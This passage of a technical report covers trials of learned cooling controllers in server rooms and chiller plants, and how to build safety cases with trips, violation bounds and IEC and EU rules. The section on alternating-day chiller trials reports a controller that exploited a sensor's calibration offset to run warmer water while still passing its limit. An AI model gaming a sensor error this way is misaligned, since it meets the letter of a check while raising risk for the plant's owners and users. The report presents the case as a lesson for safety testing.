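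Zhan and colleagues tested DeepThermal at four Chinese power stations and reported detailed results for two. Operators applied DeepThermal's recommendations, and the team compared combustion efficiency with its value at the start of the test.

| Power station | Load | Length of test | Largest gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 points |
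| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 points |

Gains of this size are valuable because half a point of efficiency, by the paper's estimate, saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But the tests had no comparison group, and the table gives the largest gain in each test instead of the average. If nothing improved and efficiency varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 12 readings would still be about 0.33 points above the first, on average. Operators may also run a boiler better when a research team is watching.

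Other measurements make pure chance a less likely explanation. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1°C, and in the 300 MW test, the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38%. Both changes suggest better combustion. The tests therefore support a short-term benefit, but an hour is too short to reveal deposits that build up on boiler tubes over weeks.

An advisory trial tests the policy and the operators together. If operators apply 95% of the advice, the 5% they reject may include every dangerous proposal, so the plant's database should record each rejection and the reason for it. The DeepThermal paper doesn't report how many recommendations operators rejected. The trial should stop if operators frequently reject advice on safety grounds, or if an aisle warms after they apply advice meant to cool it.

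In the server room, the policy would produce 6,336 settings a day, far more than anyone can check. The owner could show operators one set of recommendations an hour, but that would test a controller that acts hourly. Operators who approve every setting without checking it provide no protection.

### Controlling part of the plant

Zhan and colleagues tested the policy in two data-centre rooms that served a large video-sharing site. At first, the operator let it control only four cooling units in each room, while PID loops ran the others. The four units stood in pairs on opposite sides of the room and mainly affected two cold aisles and one hot aisle. After good results, the operator let the policy control six units and then all of them, 11 in Room A and 10 in Room B.

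The longest test used four units in Room B. The policy ran them for 14 days, from 17 June to 1 July 2024, and the PID loops ran them for the next 14. Cooling energy as a percentage of server energy was lower under the policy at every server load, and the difference was greatest at high loads. Both controllers kept the two most affected cold aisles below 25°C.

The two-week test is good evidence that the policy can run continuously without gradually developing problems. It is weaker evidence about the size of the saving, because each controller ran only once and the comparison matched server load but not weather. It cannot show which controller is safer, since neither broke the limit.

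A shorter test ran the PID loop on one unit and the policy on another in the same room while the load on one server rack dropped and rose sharply. The PID loop left its fan speed unchanged and barely moved its valve, while the policy adjusted its unit promptly. Side-by-side tests remove the difference in weather, but each unit also affects the air around the other.

Units still under PID control can hide a fault in the learned controller. Suppose the policy's four units supply 20 kW too little cooling. The PID loops on the other units detect the warmer air and supply the missing 20 kW, so the aisles stay cool. When the policy controls every unit, no PID loops will compensate. During a partial trial, the owner should monitor the PID units as closely as the policy's units, and stop the trial if the PID units supply much more cooling than usual for the same load. The owner should also stop if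 an aisle exceeds 24.5°C or a switch to the fallback can't be explained.

This is also the best stage for planned fault tests, such as switching off one cooling unit, because a familiar controller still runs the rest of the room.

### Controlling the whole plant

The table shows the cooling units' energy use in both rooms, as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Trial in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
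|---|---|---|
| PID loops, two days in May | 4.42 and 4.32% | 6.03 and 6.04% |
| Policy on four units, three days in May | 3.62 to 3.68% | 5.16 to 5.19% |
| Policy on six units, six days in September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units, late October to mid-November | 3.40% (24 hours) | 4.85% (55 hours) |

The reported improvement of 14 to 21% covers the cooling units inside the room but not the chillers that supply them with cold water. In Room A, the units' average power fell from about 24 kW to about 20 kW, while the servers drew around 550 kW.

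The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have shifted some energy use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this when the policy took over all the units in the autumn. Chilled-water pump speed and incoming water temperature stayed about the same, and the cooling units' energy use fell. This check also partly addresses the objection that the table compares autumn results with a baseline from May.

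The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours across all configurations between January and December 2024, and the team observed no violation of the 25°C limit. The team warns that the safety penalties in the reward may not be enough under special conditions, and notes that it tested only one commercial site.

Other methods trained on operating records broke a limit on real equipment. The team built a test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit and collected 61 days of records. They then compared seven controllers at three server loads, for six hours each. Two used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed the rig's 22°C limit. One was CCA, a cooling method designed to learn by trial and error, which the team trained on the records instead. The other was CQL, a standard offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. The team's own policy had no violations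 on the rig.

CQL failed even though it is a pessimistic method and the rig's records were more varied than those from the commercial rooms. The absence of violations in the two rooms is therefore evidence for the particular policies that ran there, not for offline reinforcement learning in general. Even for the team's own policy, 18 hours without a violation on the rig would rule out only hourly violation probabilities above 15%, at 95% confidence.

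### Alternating days in two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues used a stronger design for measuring savings. They alternated the learned controller and the existing rule-based one daily for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

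An owner can copy this design to measure energy use, but a safety analysis has to include the two hours after each handover. The risk may be highest then, because the controller may have taken over a warm room with half-closed valves.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. They also grew during the trial. The team suggests that this was because the controller had more data by then, engineers had fixed software faults, and cooler weather left more room for savings. The experiment could not separate these explanations. The paper reports no comparisons between versions of the controller, because testing even one change would have required running two versions side by side for long enough to cover varied conditions.

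Writing down the limits was also difficult, because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never needed to list every one in advance. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the software handed control back to the old controller. Some measurement limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team relaxed these. Both controllers met the measurement limits most of the time, at about the same rate.

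This trial therefore had violations, although the limits mostly concerned comfort and normal operation. It also shows why an owner needs to record the date of every change to a limit. If the server-room limit rose from 25 to 26°C halfway through a trial and the engineers recounted using the new limit, earlier violations between 25 and 26°C would disappear from the total.

One controller exploited a sensor error. The chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, which had an upper limit of 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. This was efficient, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same setting would have sent out water at 47°F. Routine maintenance can make a tested policy unsafe, so a trial should include some.

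The plant accepted commands from the learned controller only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the old controller if a measurement went past its limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if the software produced no action. Either company could also end the trial at any time, and only an operator could restart it.

These results do not show that records alone are enough. The controller retrained every day on new data from the plant and chose an exploratory action 5% of the time. The old controller's records were about ten times as plentiful, but the team eventually left them out because the model learned the effects of some pumps only from the learned controller's own data. Zhan and colleagues succeeded with narrow PID records, possibly because they built the room's layout and a physical symmetry into their model, so an owner can't assume such records will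 be enough in another plant.

### Yokogawa's industrial controllers

Reinforcement learning has since become an ordinary product in process control. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that the CENTUM plant control system includes AI functions as standard from version R7.02, which went on sale on 19 November 2026.

Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, describes repeated training cycles on a simulator of the process, after which the plant's operator evaluates the result before use. A simulator can draw on plant records, but training on one still differs from training on a fixed log without trial and error.

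According to Le Fil IA, the technique was first proved at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where the AI controlled two valves on a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. The plant officially adopted it in 2023 and used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than under manual control. The interlocks and safety instruments stayed in place, and the production team could switch the AI off and return to normal operation.

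In October 2025, Yokogawa announced the commissioning of several AI control agents at a large gas plant run by the oil company Aramco. Le Fil IA reports that early measurements there show 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine (the liquid that removes acid gases) and about 5% less use of electricity. These deployments are a precedent for starting with a few valves and keeping the existing protection, but they are not evidence about controllers trained only on records.

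### A formal version of cautious commissioning

Engineers usually decide by judgement how quickly to give a controller more freedom. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace that judgement with an algorithm, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). They first train a policy on records with two extra inputs, a target for the total reward and a target for the total safety cost. The real cost often misses its target in either direction, so PLS treats the targets as two dials and measures what they do:

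1. Start with a pair of targets already known to be safe.
2. Run the policy with these targets and measure the actual reward and cost.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth curve or surface from a few measurements and gives an uncertainty at every point.
4. Admit a new pair of targets only if its estimated cost stays within the limit after allowances for uncertainty and for how quickly cost can change between pairs.
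5. Among the admitted pairs that might lead to further safe ones, test the most uncertain.
6. When little uncertainty remains, search the admitted pairs for the highest reward.

The allowance for uncertainty is large. If there are N candidate pairs and the owner permits a probability Δ of ever choosing an unsafe one, the allowance at test j is √(2 ln(Nj²π²/(6Δ))) standard deviations. For 100 candidates and Δ = 5%, the allowance is 4.0 standard deviations at the first test and 5.3 at the twentieth.

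Suppose the server-room owner wants the temperature to exceed 24°C for no more than two hours a day, and adjusts only one dial. At the present setting, the estimate is 0.8 hours with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the cautious estimate is 0.8 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.4 hours. If a full turn of the dial can add at most three hours, the owner may turn it by up to (2 − 1.4)/3, or a fifth of a turn.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the expected cost is within the limit at every setting tried. It assumes that the starting point is safe, that the Gaussian process is a suitable model, and that the owner knows how quickly cost can change. Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, and only PLS kept the average cost within the limit on all nine. On one task, the same kind of policy with fixed targets had 2.23 times the permitted cost.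 Adjusting the targets lowered this to 0.77, while the reward score fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. The team concedes that a few unsafe deployments may still occur because an accurate Gaussian process is not always available.

PLS limits an average, not the probability of a violation. The owner also has to choose a cost that varies during ordinary operation. If the cost were the number of violations of the 25°C limit, every early measurement would be zero, and the algorithm would learn nothing about how close the next setting is to exceeding the limit.

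The robots start every run from the same position, but a server room retains heat from one day to the next, and the weather changes. The owner would therefore have to return to a cautious setting and measure again when conditions change.

### What 2,000 clean hours show

If a controller runs for 2,000 independent hours without a violation, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻³, on the probability of a violation in any hour. At that bound, about 13 hours a year would have a violation. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one violation in 11 years, an owner would need 300,000 hours (34 years) without a violation.

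Even the bound of 1.5 × 10⁻³ is too favourable for Zhan and colleagues' two rooms, because the 2,000 hours combine several configurations, and in many of them PID loops still ran most of the cooling units. In the paper's main comparison, the policy controlled every unit for only about 79 hours, 24 in Room A and 55 in Room B. For those hours, the bound is 3.8 × 10⁻² an hour, or about 330 hours a year. The rooms also have different sensors and numbers of cooling units, so the same policy could not run both without changes. Room A's 24 hours alone rule out only an hourly probability above about 12%.

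During the experiments, the team also tuned the balance between saving energy and imitating the records, so the total may include more than one version of the policy.

All 79 hours of full control fell between 30 October and 12 November. There were no midsummer trials of full control, so the rule gives no bound for that season.

Neighbouring hours are not independent either. In September, the policy controlled six units in each room during the same six days, in the same building, so the second room's hours covered no new weather. The 79 hours of full control are only about three days, and three days without a violation rule out only a daily violation probability above 63%. If dangerous conditions tend to last a week, the full 2,000 hours count as 12 separate trials, and the 13 bad hours a year that could not be ruled out become about 11 bad weeks.

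Human intervention can also make the total look better. If an engineer sees an aisle reach 24.8°C and returns control to the PID loops, the hour counts as free of violations. The owner should therefore record every intervention and count it as a failure of the learned controller unless the engineers can show that no violation would have followed. The paper does not report how often anyone intervened.

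The hours can still rule out a badly faulty controller. A policy that broke the limit once a week on average would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of running for 2,000 independent hours without a violation. It would have about a 62% chance of completing the 79 hours of full control without one.

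## Writing the safety case

By the end of the trials, the owner of the server room has test results from the records, the model, the simulator and the plant. A safety case organizes these results into an argument that others can check, and lists what would make it fail.

The thermostat that cuts power to the largest computing jobs at 27°C can illustrate the parts of a safety case. Suppose the servers start to fail at 32°C. The *claim* is that the thermostat keeps every cold aisle below 32°C. The *evidence* is a test in which an engineer warmed its sensor to 27°C and the power went off four seconds later. The *argument* connects the evidence to the claim. Even if all cooling stopped at 600 kW, the air would take ten seconds to warm from 27 to 32°C, so the power would go off in time. The *assumptions* are what must also be true for the argument to hold, for example that the sensor hangs where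 the air is warmest.

A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail. An old repair ticket might show that an aisle once reached 33°C even though the thermostat was working, which contradicts the claim. The engineer's stopwatch might have been faulty, which discredits the evidence. Or the jobs that keep running might produce enough heat to reach 32°C. This last defeater is the easiest to miss, because the conclusion can be wrong even if every document is accurate. A useful case lists every defeater, along with how it was resolved or a clear note that it hasn't been.

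### What "acceptably safe" has to settle

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose a top-level argument for systems that learn by reinforcement. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and the case has to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. Four claims support it:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour, the change introduces no new hazard.
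- If no safe change is possible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli do not specify the evidence for any of the four claims. They have in mind a system that keeps learning while it runs, but the server-room policy stays fixed between retrainings, so here the claim about changes covers each retraining. The room's fail-safe state is control by the fallback, because switching everything off would stop the cooling.

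They warn that too many constraints can make a system less safe. In the server room, limiting how fast the valves may open would do this, so the fixed limits restrict only closing. Their argument also raises the question of who carries the risk. The owner benefits from the energy saving, but the servers may belong to customers, who would reasonably want a say in how much risk is acceptable.

The thermostat cannot stop an aisle from passing 25°C, because it acts only at 27°C. The owner therefore needs separate claims about the 25°C limit and about harm to the servers.

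### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. At each stage, the team produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it, and returns to an earlier stage if a requirement isn't met. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to get past several unsafe zones and one obstacle to reach a goal.

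1. *Scoping.* The team decides what the system must achieve. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team translates these into requirements for the learned component. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so they carry over unchanged.
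3. *Data management.* The original AMLAS produces datasets here. AMLAS-RL produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.
4. *Model learning.* The developers choose the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests, which are 1,000 missions with randomly placed objects.
5. *Verification.* The separate team runs 500 random missions and 250 that start close to the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 missions to build a simplified probability model, which software can check against the requirements.
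6. *Deployment.* Engineers integrate the policy, test the complete system in operational scenarios and log the sequence of states that leads to each error.

| Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached in at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
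| Collisions in at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests because averaging over random missions hid a weakness. In targeted missions that started near the obstacle, it missed two requirements, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage.

Some of the evidence in the example is also weak. With 60.2% success in 1,000 missions, the 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 57.7%, so the internal tests did not establish 60%. By the same reasoning, 57.6% success in 250 missions does not establish that the true rate is below 60%. The second requirement limits the number of steps in every mission, but the tests report an average of 15.94, which is compatible with many missions above 20. The printed formula for reaching the goal refers to state 2, which the paper defines as a collision. The results suggest that only the text is wrong, but an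 assessor should still read each formula against the requirement it stands for, because the software will check a wrong formula without flagging the mistake.

### When the data are fixed records

AMLAS-RL assesses data on four properties: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the vehicle example, a simulator supplies the data, so the developers can fill a gap by changing the training plan, for instance by starting more missions near the obstacle. An owner working from two years of server-room records cannot fill gaps this way. The checks on the records cover the four properties, but the three plans must also address further questions.

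The training plan has to state what replaces exploration. For each setting the policy will use differently from the operators, the plan should name the evidence for that setting's effect, whether a setpoint test, a retuning or a physical law. It should also state how training keeps the policy near the conditions that evidence covers, and how the engineers chose the strength of this restriction without trying several values on the plant.

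The verification plan must specify which records the developers will never see. If the policy fails on these records and the developers adjust it in response, a pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence, and after several attempts the team needs records from a new period. Because the logs contain another controller's actions, the plan must also specify which separately built simulator and which plant tests will show how the new policy behaves.

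The plans also need to specify what happens when a requirement fails. For a simulated vehicle, going back to the third stage would mainly take computing time. For the server room, it may require a planned test at 600 kW with one cooling unit off, which might have to wait until the next summer. The alternative is to go back to the first stage and remove that condition from the claim.

### Assuming that the controller fails

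The simplest kind of safety case relies on independent protection to prevent harm whatever the policy commands, so it does not assume that the policy is safe. The owner does not have to explain how the neural network works, but must estimate how often the policy's commands will require the protection to act.

If the policy has controlled the room for 2,000 hours without a violation, the upper bound, as with the commercial trials, is 1.5 × 10⁻³ violations an hour, or about 13 a year. We pessimistically assume that the room reaches 27°C after every violation, placing a *demand* on the trip. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, it would then fail 0.13 times a year, or about once every eight years.

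*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives this multiplication for protection that has to act less than once a year (*low-demand mode*). The standards measure such protection by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Above one demand a year, they use the trip's frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) instead.

Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and an engineer tests it every year and repairs any fault. Each fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time, which can be the source of the figure of one failure in 100 demands. If demands are rare, most faults are repaired before a demand occurs, and multiplying the demand rate by 1% gives the right frequency of accidents.

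With 13 demands a year, the first demand after a fault comes about four weeks later. It causes an accident and reveals the fault, and the trip is then repaired. The figure of 0.13 also counts the later demands that the trip would have missed if it had stayed broken, which brings the total to about six and a half per fault. The actual frequency of accidents is close to the frequency of faults, 0.02 a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Monthly testing would lower the accident frequency to about 0.008 a year.

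The simple product overstates this risk about sevenfold, but only if the fault is hidden. If the trip fails because one overheating event in 100 is too fast for it, each event carries that risk separately and the 0.13 figure is correct. The owner therefore has to find out why the trip fails as well as how often.

The owner could also reduce the demands on the trip, but showing with 95% confidence that they come less than once a year takes three years without one. Adding a second trip is quicker. If each trip fails once in 100 demands and one fault in ten disables both, the pair fails about once in 900 demands. At 13 demands a year, that leaves 0.014 unanswered demands a year, about ten times as many as if the trips failed independently.

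The strongest defeater is that a learned policy can fail in a way the trip's designers did not consider. PID loops usually fail one at a time, but a single bad output from the policy can reduce cooling from all 11 units at once. Cutting the largest jobs may then remove too little heat. The owner should calculate the effect of this failure, then test it in the room at 600 kW with every setting at the lowest value the fixed limits allow.

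This kind of case suits hazards with a measurable warning sign, enough time to act and an action that reliably works. It does not address valve wear from constant movement. It also has a commercial cost, because each of the 13 trips a year would kill customers' jobs.

### What an ordinary control system may claim

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) limit how much credit the policy itself can receive. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. The owner of a server room can borrow the rules even though a server room is not a process plant.

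The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) forbids anyone to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously, placing a demand on protection, less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Ed Marszal, who has sat on the related American standards committee since 1994, explains in the Kenexis podcast on functional safety that the 2016 edition keeps this limit. He considers the figure pessimistic for hardware, since at that rate a plant with 100 control loops would have about ten such failures a year. But ordinary control systems often have weak control over changes, so people introduce faults that hardware statistics leave out.

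The *safety integrity levels* (SIL), four bands of reliability with increasingly strict design requirements, also begin at this limit. The lowest band for a function in continuous use, SIL 1, covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. Anyone who claims a rate below 10⁻⁵ is therefore claiming a safety function and has to design it as one. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, sets the same limit.

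The figure of 10⁻⁵ an hour is a floor on the dangerous failure rate an owner may assume, and a new controller needs evidence that it achieves the assumed rate. An IEC text reproduced in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* lists the conditions in IEC 61508 for leaving a control system outside the safety functions. The owner must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour, demonstrate that the system achieves the assumed rate, identify its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep it separate from all safety systems. After 2,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the policy has been shown only to have a rate of no more than 1.5 × 10⁻³ an hour, which is 150 times the floor.

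The claim that the room passes 25°C in at most 5% of years is equivalent to a rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, spread evenly over the year, which is below the floor. An ordinary controller alone can claim about 8.4% a year at best. If the owner treats a reading above 25°C as a dangerous failure and relies on the policy alone to meet the 5% claim, the policy becomes a SIL 1 function. According to Lundteigen, the current IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in such functions. One of her reasons is that training data only imply a specification, so reviewers have no explicit one to check the software against.

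These rules also apply to the safety filter and the fallback if they run on the ordinary control system. When such a system is used as a protection layer, IEC allows a claimed risk reduction factor of less than ten. The filter and fallback could therefore reduce the 13 demands a year to slightly more than 1.3 at best, and only if whatever causes the policy's error doesn't also stop them from working. A safety case can claim little more for operators. HSE typically assumes that a person fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, or one in 100 with exceptional care over alarms and training.

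### Staying where the old record applies

A different argument is based on the old controller. Its premises are that the PID loops ran the room acceptably, that the new policy stays within the conditions those loops encountered, and that a detector hands control to the fallback when the policy leaves those conditions. This argument appeals to engineers because it uses the evidence they trust most.

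At best, the owner can show that the room is about as safe as before, because the argument is limited by the old record. Two years without a violation can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of up to 1.5 violations a year. Even 20 such years would only lower that limit to 0.15.

The conditions need a written definition. Roza and colleagues recommend an *operational design domain*, which describes all the circumstances in which the system is meant to run. For the server room, it would include loads, weather, the number of working units and the permitted combinations of settings. The evidence then has to show that the detector triggers when the room leaves this domain, and that the fallback can recover from any state the policy has put the room in.

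Even a perfect detector does not remove the main defeater, because it checks one step at a time and the risk may depend on how often each state occurs. Suppose the aisles were above 24°C for 1% of the time under the PID loops, and this led to one violation in five years. The new policy saves energy by running warmer and spends 20% of its time above 24°C. If each hour above 24°C is as risky as before, the room will now average four violations a year, even though the PID loops had visited every one of those states. During the trial, the owner has to compare the time spent near the limit with that under the PID loops, and reject the argument if it is much higher.

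Roza and colleagues' results supply another defeater, since their detector raised no alarm for some of the vehicle's crashes. They suggest using the detector to derive an upper bound on failure. For example, if there is a 30% probability that a state is unfamiliar, the risk of failure from unfamiliarity should be below 30%. That bound doesn't cover wrong decisions in familiar states. They also argue that traditional functional-safety standards fail to address machine learning properly. They prefer SOTIF, an approach from the car industry for identifying harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Traditional functional-safety methods are used mainly to find faults, and a policy that closes the wrong valve may have no fault in this sense.

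This argument suits a policy that departs only slightly from long-established practice, but it is a poor fit for one that saves energy by running the room closer to the limit.

### Relying on a bound from model error

The most mathematical safety case relies on a limit to how far the plant can stray from the model. Under the stability-based bound given earlier, the plant can pass 25°C only when the model passes 24.67°C. If the model stays below 24.67°C in 60 simulated years, the rule of three puts the plant's annual chance of passing 25°C at 5% at most, with 95% confidence.

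The simulated years must be independent, but the records contain only two summers. The owner needs longer weather records and a justified forecast of server load before relying on the figure of 60.

The bound does not hold if the new policy takes the plant to settings where the step error is larger than anyone measured. This defeater matters most because the log may not reveal it. In the aisle with a single logged rule, a model with the wrong sign for the effect of cooling had no error on the records. Setpoint tests across the permitted range, together with physical limits on how quickly an aisle can warm, can remove much of this doubt.

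Such a case is strongest for slow temperature changes with healthy equipment. The bound does not cover a drifting sensor or an operator's mistake, and the 10⁻⁵ floor applies however good the mathematics is. The bound is more useful for choosing a temperature margin, or for arguing that the trip will seldom have to act, than as the servers' only protection.

### Standards for AI and European law

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the first international document on this subject. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), whose introduction warns that a model is incorrect if its training data miss important cases. It adds that continued learning undermines earlier verification, because the system's behaviour moves away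 from what engineers tested.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A server-room policy behind a hard-wired trip belongs to the second group. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is unchanged from the original document and the text includes details on machine learning. The project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

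The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include safety components used in operating critical digital infrastructure or built into certain products that need third-party assessment. The Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. On that reading, a learned trip in a critical data centre would count as such a component, but a policy that runs the everyday cooling probably would not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show suitable accuracy and robustness.

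As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to, at the latest, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An owner should therefore use the dates in the Act as amended.

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning and which perform safety functions. A policy that only sets fans and valves performs no safety function, provided the safety case gives it no such role. The regulation can still affect an owner who retrofits a controller. A digital change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or raises a risk and the machine then needs new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial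 modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case should state how confident its readers should be. Bragg and Habli repeat the principle of computing confidence in the argument and revising it as evidence arrives. This principle comes from earlier work on safety cases that are updated during operation.

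Suppose the trip fails once in 100 demands, but there is a 5% chance that it shares a fault with the controller and will fail whenever the controller does. Its average probability of failure is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. About five of those six percentage points come from the doubt about independence, so the owner would gain far more from tracing the trip's wiring than from buying a more reliable thermostat. The owner could not have learned this from a safety case that contained only the claim "the trip is independent".

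Sceptics reply that nobody measured the 5% doubt. IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, and Lundteigen notes that PFD and PFH leave out some types of failure. Combining such numbers also requires engineers to judge how the doubts are related, which is harder than judging each doubt separately. If a case needs ten claims and each has 95% confidence, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% if the doubts are independent, 95% if they all have the same cause, and could be as low as 50%. A single score can also hide a fatal gap in one claim if the other nine are strong.

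The 10⁻⁵ floor is a kind of compromise, a number that a committee set pessimistically to cover human errors nobody could count. The sceptics have the better argument about the overall score. An owner should put numbers and confidence levels on things somebody has counted, such as hours, tests and faults, and describe the remaining doubts in words, as defeaters. Invented probabilities like the 5% are still worth using privately to decide which doubt to investigate first.

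### A one-page skeleton for the server room

This version relies on independent protection for the servers. The entries are what the case would have to contain, with invented results.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | While the servers draw 300 to 600 kW and at most one cooling unit is out of service, a cold aisle passes 32°C no more than 0.05 times a year on average. |
| Scope | One version of the policy, with its fixed limits, filter and fallback, in the room as it stands. Retraining, new servers or a replaced chiller suspend the case. |
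| Argument | Two trips of different design cut enough server power at 27°C, whatever the policy commands. The calculation gives the filter, fallback and operators no credit. |
| Evidence on demands | 2,000 hours of full control without a violation, including summer afternoons. Upper bound: 13 demands a year at 95% confidence. |
| Evidence on the trips | Fault histories and yearly tests supporting one failure in 100 demands for each trip. A wiring and sensor review supporting at most one shared fault in ten. Result: 0.014 unanswered demands a year. |
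| Evidence on the room | A test at 600 kW with one unit off and every other setting at its permitted minimum, in which the trips kept all aisles below 32°C. |
| Assumptions | Each trip has its own thermometer, wiring and power supply. Jobs stay off until an operator resets the trip. Nobody raises the trip temperature without reopening the case. |
| Defeaters still open | The 2,000 hours may contain only a few independent spells of weather. Both trips act by cutting computing jobs, so a fault in the power switches could defeat them together. |
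| The 25°C limit | No claim of 5% a year. The model bound and the comparison with the PID records support an operating target, and the owner logs every violation. |
| Conditions for stopping | Control returns to the PID loops after any trip, any failed trip test or any unexplained five-minute prediction error above 0.1°C beyond the measured noise, until engineers find the cause. |
| Decision | An assessor who did not build the controller accepts or rejects each open defeater in writing, with a date for review before the next summer. |
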